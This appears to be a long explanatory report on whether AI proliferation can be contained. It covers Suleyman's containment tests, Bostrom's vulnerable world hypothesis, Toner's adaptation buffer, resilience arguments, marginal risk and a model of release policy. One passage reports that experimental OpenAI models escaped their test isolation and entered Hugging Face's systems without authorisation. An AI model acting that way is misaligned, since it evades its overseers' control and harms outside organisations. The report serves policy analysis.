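# Whether the mass spread of AI can be prevented without losing its benefits, and whether societies can control it as it grows more autonomous

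## The question and the terms it needs

The proliferation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of an AI capability to people, companies and states that did not develop it. Much of this spread is desirable, because a system that diagnoses illness or writes software does little good if only one laboratory can use it. But the spread can also enable people to carry out cyberattacks or cause engineered pandemics that they could not have managed alone. The first question is whether anyone can keep the dangerous abilities from spreading without losing the useful ones. The second is whether societies can stay in control of AI systems that act with less and less human direction.

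Mustafa Suleyman posed both questions in 2023. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later Inflection AI, and he now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from a book, Suleyman (2023) asked whether any entity can "prevent mass proliferation while capturing the immense power and benefits" of the coming technologies. He also asked whether, as autonomy increases, anyone or anything can hope for "meaningful control at the macro level". In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar treat AI and synthetic biology (the design and redesign of living organisms) as a single wave of technology, and they call the ability to control it containment.

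Their answer is openly contradictory, since they say that containment does not look possible and that it must be possible. They doubt it is possible because almost every foundational technology became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely, and because rivalry between states, large profits and an open research culture now push AI the same way whatever regulators do. They say it must be possible because of what happens if containment fails. That is a good reason to want containment, but it is not evidence that anyone can achieve it, and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that nobody had a plan.

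The book warns of catastrophe, which would come from leaving the technology open to everyone, and of a surveillance dystopia, which would come from governments watching everyone to prevent catastrophe. Stagnation, which would follow from a ban, is a smaller part of the argument. Suleyman and Bhaskar claim that societies that stop developing technology tend to become unstable and collapse. They hope for a "narrow path" between openness and closure.

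### What counts as containment

Suleyman defines containment more broadly than the word suggests, as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms that constrain a technology at every level. He does not mean sealing it in a magic box, except perhaps for rogue malware or pathogens. He prefers the image of guardrails, which must be strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe. In a book chapter that his publisher reprinted, Suleyman (2025, *From the Page*) adds that containment covers any stage of development or deployment, and that in some circumstances it means preventing a technology from proliferating.

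The phrase "in some circumstances" matters because Suleyman can count a technology as contained even after it has spread across the world. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he cited passenger aircraft, which are used worldwide, as a success because a very strict licensing regime made them safe. He also said that the proliferation of AI is inevitable but that human control of it remains possible. Answering "no" to his question about proliferation therefore does not settle his question about control.

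Suleyman has since used the word more narrowly. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined "contain" as "secure and control" and paired it with "align", which means making a system care enough about people not to harm them. By January 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, he was defining containment as the ability to set boundaries on an AI system and restrict its agency. From here on, this report uses the word in its 2023 sense, which concerned a whole society rather than a single AI system.

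His view of refusal has also changed. The book judged moratoriums unlikely and stepping away "no option". International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he said companies should stop entirely if they cannot align a system. The two positions are compatible, since the later one concerns only systems that nobody can align. But the later position assumes that somebody can make every developer stop, and the same report quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calling a stop or a pause "infeasible".

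### Weights, training and compute

Whether AI can be contained depends heavily on what an AI model is physically. A model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights. A cluster of computers runs through an enormous amount of text and other data, repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the data and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes and, by extension, the chips that supply it.

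Training a language model takes far more computation than answering a question with it. Engineers estimate that training a standard model with N weights on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Generating one token of output takes about 2N, so one training run uses roughly as much compute as generating 3D tokens. For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to generate 45 trillion tokens of output. Answering a user's question may take a few thousand tokens.

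At two bytes per weight, the same model is a 140-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive and can run on one server with a few specialised chips. The most capable models are larger, and systems that reason at length before answering, or that run in thousands of copies, use a great deal of compute at inference as well as in training. Even so, running a copy of a leading model takes far less equipment than making one, which requires an industrial plant.

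Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch how customers use the model, refuse requests and close accounts. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify by further training. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

### How a capability spreads

AI spreads most completely when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the recipient gets the whole model and needs only the hardware to run it. An intruder or disloyal employee who copies the weights gets the same thing without the developer's consent. Good security can make theft harder, but it can't stop a rival from publishing its own weights.

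Distillation is a way to copy a model without access to the file. Someone puts a large number of questions to the model, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. The copy is usually imperfect, and the copier still has to pay for training, but the original developer has already done the expensive work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Distillation is hard to block because the questions can look like ordinary customer use.

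A person may also use the model on the developer's servers, either by paying for it or, if the developer would refuse them, through a false identity, a stolen account or an intermediary. Such a user has the capability only while the account lasts, and this is the only route on which the developer can still cut off access.

In independent development, another laboratory reaches the same ability with its own chips, its own staff and published methods, without using the first developer's files or servers. No precaution by the first developer can prevent this. Only limits on the other laboratory or on the chips it needs would stop it, so this route, more than any other, makes containment a matter for states.

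### Suleyman's nine tests

In the 2023 article, Suleyman lists nine questions for judging how readily a society could contain any given technology. He offers them as prompts for finding "promising avenues" and doesn't weight them or set a pass mark.

He asks whether a technology is general or specific, because every additional use makes control harder. AI is closer to a computer, which has countless uses, than to a nuclear weapon, which has one, so he favours narrower systems. In his 2025 essay, he cites a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a medical journal's diagnostic case challenges, against about 20% for doctors, and argues that such specialised tools are easier to contain. The example is less reassuring than it seems, because the system works by directing general-purpose language models, which have to be built first.

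He asks whether a technology is moving from physical form towards information, since information is hard to contain. A trained model is information, though the machines that run it are physical. He also asks how fast price and complexity are falling. In AI, the most advanced training runs have become more expensive, but the cost of any given level of ability falls after somebody first reaches it.

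Substitutes matter because people give up a technology more easily when something else does the job, as with the chemicals that replaced CFCs in refrigerators. General-purpose AI has no ready substitute, unless a large collection of narrow systems turns out to be one. Suleyman also asks about asymmetric impact, the power of something small to damage something large, such as a drone swarm against a conventional army. AI has some of this power, since one person with a capable model can attempt what used to need a skilled team. How much power it adds in practice is an empirical question.

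AI scores worse on autonomy than it did when he wrote. Developers now build agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and use tools with little human direction. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* recounts that in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got around the restrictions meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without authorisation. Nobody had instructed them to attack an outside organisation. But autonomy is partly a design choice. Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 commits its models to accept human intervention and shutdown.

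Refusing AI means giving up a strategic advantage. Suleyman contrasts chemical weapons, whose advantages are limited, with AI, where getting ahead promises large economic and military gains, and concludes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions". His question about offence and defence has no settled answer for AI, because attackers and engineers can use the same skill to find a flaw in a program, whether to exploit it or repair it, and much depends on who finds the flaw first.

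AI looks most containable on his last question, about resource and engineering constraints. Advanced chips require specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge. Suleyman told Axios that control will remain possible because AI runs on chips and fibre-optic cables, and that the internet is "quite a well-policed environment" even for open-source models. But Axios also cited a survey of 213 AI experts by the polling firm Generation Lab, in which only 19% were confident that humans will stay in control. Training a leading model also takes far more computing power than running a modest one, so scarce chips are much less of a constraint on someone who already has a copy of a modest model. Suleyman himself claims only a near-term benefit from the scarcity.

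Most of the nine answers count against containment. But three of the unfavourable or unsettled answers, on generality, autonomy, and the balance of offence and defence, depend partly on what developers choose to build. This is presumably why he framed them as avenues.

### Two criticisms of the book

Reviewers have criticised the remedies in Suleyman's *The Coming Wave*, which ends with ten steps, including safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, audits, export controls, treaties and a popular movement. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, called most of them "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost, and complained that Suleyman "admits" his options are unrealistic. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave* (2024), found many of the proposals "deeply naive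 and unrealistic". They objected in particular to the Apollo comparison, because landing on the moon was a daunting engineering problem with a clear finish, whereas AI safety across many countries is more like reducing poverty, which takes more than money and engineering. They also doubted that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere.

The charge holds against the programme as a whole but is weaker against its individual steps. Suleyman says at the outset that containment looks impossible, so the admission Worley found is the book's premise. Some of the steps can still slow AI even if the full set fails to contain it completely. Mitcham and Fuchs themselves quote the book's more modest claim that the wave can be slowed "for some period of time and in some areas".

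Mitcham and Fuchs also predict that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic. They name no historian who has done so, but the criticism has merit. The metaphor assumes part of what Suleyman sets out to show, because a wave arrives everywhere and nobody can hold it back. The evidence behind it has a similar flaw. According to Worley, the book counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread around the globe. But a technology is called general-purpose largely because it has spread, so the list could hardly have included one that a society held back.

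### Which actor, which target, for how long

"Can AI be contained?" has no single answer, because it leaves out who would do the containing. A company can guard its weights, or practise staged access, giving a model first to selected users and only later, or never, to the public, but it has no power over a competitor. A state can license the developers on its territory and restrict what they export, and a group of states that includes the makers of advanced chips could do more. Suleyman thinks that governments cannot contain AI by themselves, even if they work together, and that private firms will also need new incentives. In his 2025 essay, he also asks for constant vigilance from every laboratory, start-up and government, but concedes that less safe projects may move faster. If he is right about that, the least careful of the capable developers limits what everyone else's care can achieve.

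It matters just as much whether the aim is to contain the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, so it moves as models improve. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to carry out a particular attack, and the cost of reaching it falls over time. A government might keep the frontier in a few hands for decades while each dangerous ability still passed into general use a year or two after it first appeared. Evidence that a country or a company has kept its lead is therefore of little use in judging whether novices can get last year's abilities.

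Preventing a capability from ever spreading achieves far more than delaying its spread by eight months, and people who call containment possible often mean the delay. Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. A buffer's value depends on whether anyone uses it to build resilience, the ability of a society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm once the capability is out. Eight months is ample time to repair a known flaw in widely used software, but probably far too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

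## Stop the spread, delay it, or adapt to it

The most general argument for strict control predates today's AI systems and applies to all technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept that secret for long, and no government could have collected all the glass. An actual bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

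Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing grave crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every state's cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

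Several kinds of discovery could do this. States might gain an overwhelming reason to strike first, millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up, or an experiment might go wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Destruction might also become easy enough for small groups, and this is the possibility that the spread of AI mainly affects. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. That is at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If all of them had the means to destroy a city, police who stopped 99% of them would still miss at least 80.

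This is why he expects little from milder remedies. Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and ruinous if it succeeded. Secrecy only delays inventions, since other people rediscover what one group hides. Changing people's motives would also do little. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the critical number is equally likely to lie in any of the four factors of ten below the present number of willing attackers. Halving the present number covers about 0.3 of one factor of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it removes 0.3/4, or about 7.5%, of the danger. The same arithmetic applies to the number of people who have the means. On these assumptions, a rule that halves the number of people with access to a dangerous model removes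 little of the danger, while one that cuts it a thousandfold removes about three quarters.

The remaining measures in Bostrom's analysis are preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state maintain that policing. In his deliberately extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Policing alone would not be enough against a lethal pathogen, because an attacker could work in any state that declined to monitor its citizens.

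Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He doesn't say whether surveillance and global governance would be worth having overall, and he grants that they could protect despots from rebellion or let one bad ideology take over the whole world. His conclusion also concerns a general ability to survive whatever technologies are invented. Narrower measures might give partial protection against a particular danger, such as licensing laboratories, or having a few monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

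For AI, a lot depends on how much warning there is. A surveillance system takes years to build, but in the worst case the warning might be only hours or days. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity beforehand and keeping it in reserve. He also describes a slower case, in which a dangerous technology needs special equipment at first and takes several years to become easy enough for an average person to use. Screening the few people able to use it during those years would reduce the risk while others prepared.

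Edward Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, applied the idea to AI. He argued that existing rules assume dangerous models need huge, visible computing clusters, and that small, hidden or openly released models could undermine that assumption. He cited a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

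### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments treat dangerous AI much as they treat dangerous weapons materials. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out the reasoning behind such proposals in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). On this reasoning, AI is improving quickly at programming and scientific research, and at some point it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Enough people want to do such things that some will try. Societies cannot now reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Supporters conclude that the only way to manage the risk is to prevent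 wide access to the models. Toner broadly accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion.

The regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose has three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced chips to keep them from people who should not have them. Information security means protecting the weights of any model that someone could use to do serious harm. AI safeguards are technical measures, such as training a model to refuse, that make it less likely to help an attacker. The three support one another. For example, a thief who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, but still needs enough chips to run it.

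They direct all this at terrorists and other rogue actors, and deal with rival great powers separately, through deterrence. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Hendrycks said that AI with biological capabilities would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. If he is right, governments that compete over most of AI still share an interest in keeping these capabilities away from terrorists. That would make the proposal more plausible than a treaty requiring them to give up something they wanted.

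But each of these measures depends on cooperation that nobody has yet secured. Securing one company's model weights does not stop another from publishing its own. Safeguards are most reliable while the developer still controls the model. Chip tracking helps only if a dangerous model needs chips scarce enough to track. The regime would therefore need every developer capable of building such a model to take part, and the number of capable developers grows as costs fall.

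### Toner's uranium

Toner bases her objection on that fall in costs. A government concerned with frontier models can watch a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop novices from getting AI help with smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability. That level keeps getting cheaper to reach, so the government has more people to watch every year.

She asks what nuclear non-proliferation would look like if bombs worked that way. Suppose engineers kept finding ways to make a small nuclear weapon with less uranium and less enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. As the amount needed fell, they would have to track smaller purchases and search more premises. Ordinary soil contains a few grams of uranium per tonne, so the top metre of a one-hectare field, about 15,000 tonnes of earth, holds some tens of kilograms. Once that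 was enough for a weapon without enrichment, inspectors would have to treat every farmer as a suspect. They would intrude on far more people than at the start and catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

Toner thinks AI has developed differently from nuclear technology. She estimates that something that needed a world-class cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A regime against misuse that began by inspecting data centres would then have to inspect people's homes.

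An advocate of non-proliferation could answer that the state only needs to watch the organisations that can train a model, which are far fewer than the people who can run one. This advantage could last for years, but every country with a capable developer would still have to forbid the release of dangerous weights, and the cost of training a model to a fixed level also falls over time. The answer is therefore a better argument for delaying the spread than for a permanent ban.

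Some people have told Toner that the frontier is what matters after all, because whoever has the best model can use it to defend against attackers with older ones, for example by developing vaccines against viruses that a previous model helped design. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But someone still has to make and distribute the vaccine, and having a better model doesn't make a factory produce it faster.

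Her argument allows that export controls on chips could still be useful. They can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many countries or companies can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier cluster may contain. She also doubts that features built into chips could help catch terrorists, but is more hopeful that they could help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

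### Making use of the delay

Toner proposes instead using the adaptation buffer to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. In her definition, the buffer begins when society can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before it appears at the frontier, so either earlier warning or slower spread can lengthen it. Suppose a capability appears at the frontier one January and is widely available the next. If tests had shown it was coming six months before it appeared, defenders would have eighteen months to prepare instead of twelve. If developers also delayed open release by six months, defenders would have two years.

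She therefore supports limited non-proliferation to delay the spread, including keeping new frontier models private while openly available equivalents lag behind. She also wants better forecasting, especially uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. In 2025 she judged that society could already foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens. By that reckoning, this buffer has been running since at least 2025.

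Toner has large preparations in mind. For cyberattacks, they include helping operators of power grids and water systems change their security practices, getting new defensive tools into common software before attackers have the same abilities, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For pandemics, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. Her argument has a gap, because a buffer helps only if it outlasts the preparations, and she doesn't estimate how long any of them would take.

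Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. If progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't like the world's chances. A new technique might also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to adapt. Her argument covers only misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals with dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work against the AI systems themselves.

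She also thinks that part of the dispute is about words. When she presses advocates of non-proliferation, they often turn out to want to delay open releases by a year or two, and to be at least as worried about AI escaping human control as about terrorists. Toner mostly accepts that position, but she objects when people defend it in public as an indefinite ban aimed at terrorists. She thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang really do want such a ban.

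### Resilience in place of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and told policymakers to reject non-proliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that even the cost of training the best ones is insignificant to a state, and that malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. Non-proliferation would also leave the world dependent on a few models, so one flaw could expose everyone who used them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And governments that had counted on keeping models closed would have few other defenses if somebody leaked the weights.

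They are equally sceptical of safeguards inside the model, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A marketing department may ask for a persuasive email, but so may someone planning a phishing attack, which tricks a person into giving away a password. The attacker can keep the rest of the plan in separate software, so that it never reaches the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be email filters, browser protections and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

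This is the core of their case for resilience. Much of what they recommend is useful whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But they also want to promote competition through open releases, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. However, this is harder to do with open releases, because a government can't withdraw an open-weight model once it is out.

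A reply entitled *AI is not normal technology* accepts that their policy conclusions may be right but rejects the reasoning behind them. It argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies even though its effects arrive gradually at first. Its author thinks it is especially important not to slow defenders down because AI is not normal, and wants the West to keep control of the technology's direction. One can therefore support giving defenders powerful AI and still worry about where AI is going.

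Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable risks justify exceptional powers. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think non-proliferation could gain "a few months" at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones. Prolonging it would mean restricting open weights and even paid access to capable models, and governments would face the same demand with each new technology.

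Their main precedent is computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders eventually benefited greatly, partly because they have better access to the systems they are testing. The authors admit that the early internet was less secure than this suggests, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now, and accept that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run. This position is softer than their 2025 one and close to Toner's.

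Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of this, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They conclude that government must improve. An opponent could argue from the same facts that if a state can't protect its hospitals in the time available, a second-best policy that it can carry out may be better. But one government can restrict only the companies within its reach, and a global regime would need even more cooperation than domestic resilience does.

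### Driving use out of sight

A newer objection is that restriction can increase the danger. Vinicius Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that if people lose legal access to open-weight models and have no supervised alternative, they will turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then know less about what people were doing with AI. He expects this to happen less if governments pair restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. He would prefer to let weights circulate widely and build checks into the chips that run them, though older chips would still lack those checks.

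He has good evidence that people evade controls. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

This does not show that restriction makes the world more dangerous. The smuggling case doesn't show how many chips would have reached the same buyers without controls. When employees use a public chatbot against company rules, their employer can't see what they do with it, but the chatbot's provider still can. A rule that stopped ninety of a hundred dangerous users while driving the other ten underground would reduce both visibility and danger. Gomes's argument is stronger against a rule that mainly stops law-abiding people, since determined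 attackers have the most reason to get around it.

### Attacks that are easier to launch than to survive

Resilience is hardest to achieve when an attack is much easier to launch than to withstand. Bostrom compares two imaginary weapons, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive in a world where such bombs were possible. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one such group has to succeed. He doesn't claim that anyone could make this pathogen, but he points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought biological weapons and would probably have used them. Societies can't rely on recovering from attacks and learning from them if the first attack could destroy them.

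The history of computer security is a poor guide to biological defense, because vaccines take much longer to develop and deliver than software fixes. Software defenders also learn by attacking their own systems, but the biological equivalent would involve making dangerous pathogens.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. That comparison is weak, because a capable model might help a novice work out why an experiment failed, which a web page can't do. Experiments are needed to establish how much such help matters. Their better argument, from 2026, is that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, and that governments can intervene at those points by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether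 or not the attacker used AI, and they don't require restricting models.

However, they are a form of non-proliferation, applied to laboratory supplies instead of software, and are close to what Bostrom recommends for DNA synthesis. Physical goods are easier to control than files because suppliers can check who is ordering them. But if machines for making DNA become cheap enough to put in any laboratory or garage, inspectors will have to watch more people each year, as in Toner's uranium example. The broad-spectrum antivirals and vaccines on her list could reduce the need for these controls, but they are likely to take years to develop. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restricting models will gain only months, the controls on materials would have to work on their own for most of that time.

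## Who is held back when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model may gain time, but it delays some groups more than others. A state's hackers may steal the weights or find a foreign equivalent within months, while a hospital's small IT department waits for the official release, in which case the developer would have delayed the hospital more than the hackers. Judging a decision to withhold therefore requires knowing what each group could get without the release.

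### Risk compared with what

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk of deliberate misuse that a model adds to the risk from closed models and older tools such as web search. Narayanan and Kapoor used this reasoning when they pointed out that information about bioweapons is already online.

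Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk from open models. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes how much of this harm happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

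They also applied the method. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, citing the precedent from computer security that Kapoor and Narayanan used again in 2026, but they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on a phone.

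Who is held back depends on the baseline used for comparison. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The choice can greatly change the measured risk. Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each release looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but by the tenth an attack is 63% more likely to succeed than at the start.

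Some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a company can easily misjudge a rival's model, and that one careless developer could lead many others to lower their standards at once. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, also tend to increase with the number of users, whatever the competitor does.

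The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the whole idea of marginal risk, because a laboratory with poor biosecurity isn't excused just because another is equally careless. It originally claimed that with three to ten leading developers, each must account for a large part of the total risk. A commenter showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The risk of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The correction arguably helps the original objection, since each of the three could truthfully claim to add almost nothing to the risk, even though together they create all of it.

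### Attackers, defenders and publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Both sides of the argument over that delay borrowed heavily from computer security.

An attacker gains little from a publication if he could have discovered the same thing himself, and nothing if he can't use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". How much defenders gain depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

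Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system of locks. Criminals have also used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, but they left out the other benefits of publishing.

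They also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and argued that a researcher should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to adopt. This approach suits the three developers above if they can agree on a common policy. It is less useful to a developer whose foreign rival has already published, because no joint decision can then withdraw the capability.

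### Three groups waiting for a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a preprint by Daniel Commey (2026), uses a mathematical model of these considerations to study which release policy would be best for society when a laboratory has an AI system useful for both attack and defence.

He divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic misusers have few of these options, and their number grows as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect their own systems, often with little money.

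The laboratory can keep the model on controlled servers, give it to selected defenders for a period before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will strip out any safeguards but that many casual misusers won't. In his baseline case, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective.

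If the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute, and Commey assumes that they find one at a constant rate, λ. The chance that a group is still without one after t years is e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. With a constant rate, a group that has searched for a year is no closer to success than when it began. This simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful for AI, because the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling, which should raise the rate. Commey also treats the groups' waits as independent, although one foreign release could supply everyone on the same day.

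Commey then adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ gets λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years of access. This total rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

For illustration, he assumes baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, with a discount rate of 0.35. If the model is withheld, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, whereas immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Adversaries therefore lose 0.77 discounted years of access, and defenders lose more, at 0.95.

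A policymaker may care more about access at a particular date, such as a year from now. Adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute by then, so release adds only the remaining 39%. The table assumes that the capability is equally useful to every group and counts full access as 1.

| Group | Rate of finding a substitute, per year | Average wait | Chance of having one after a year | What release adds at that date |
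|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | close to 0 | very long | close to 0 | nearly 1 |

Releasing the model therefore gives defenders more new capability than it gives sophisticated adversaries, but opportunists gain the most because they had no other way to get it. These figures can't be summed, because the same gain in capability does different amounts of harm or good depending on who has it. The last row also holds only if nobody else publishes a comparable model. If a competitor did so six months later, withholding the model would have delayed opportunists by only six months.

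The comparison between adversaries and defenders is also sensitive to the assumed numbers. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release adds 0.82 to adversaries after a year and only 0.22 to defenders. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. Commey's full calculation makes it somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Release then adds more to adversaries at any date within about the first seven months, but more to defenders after a year, 0.47 against 0.43.

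### When a head start protects anyone

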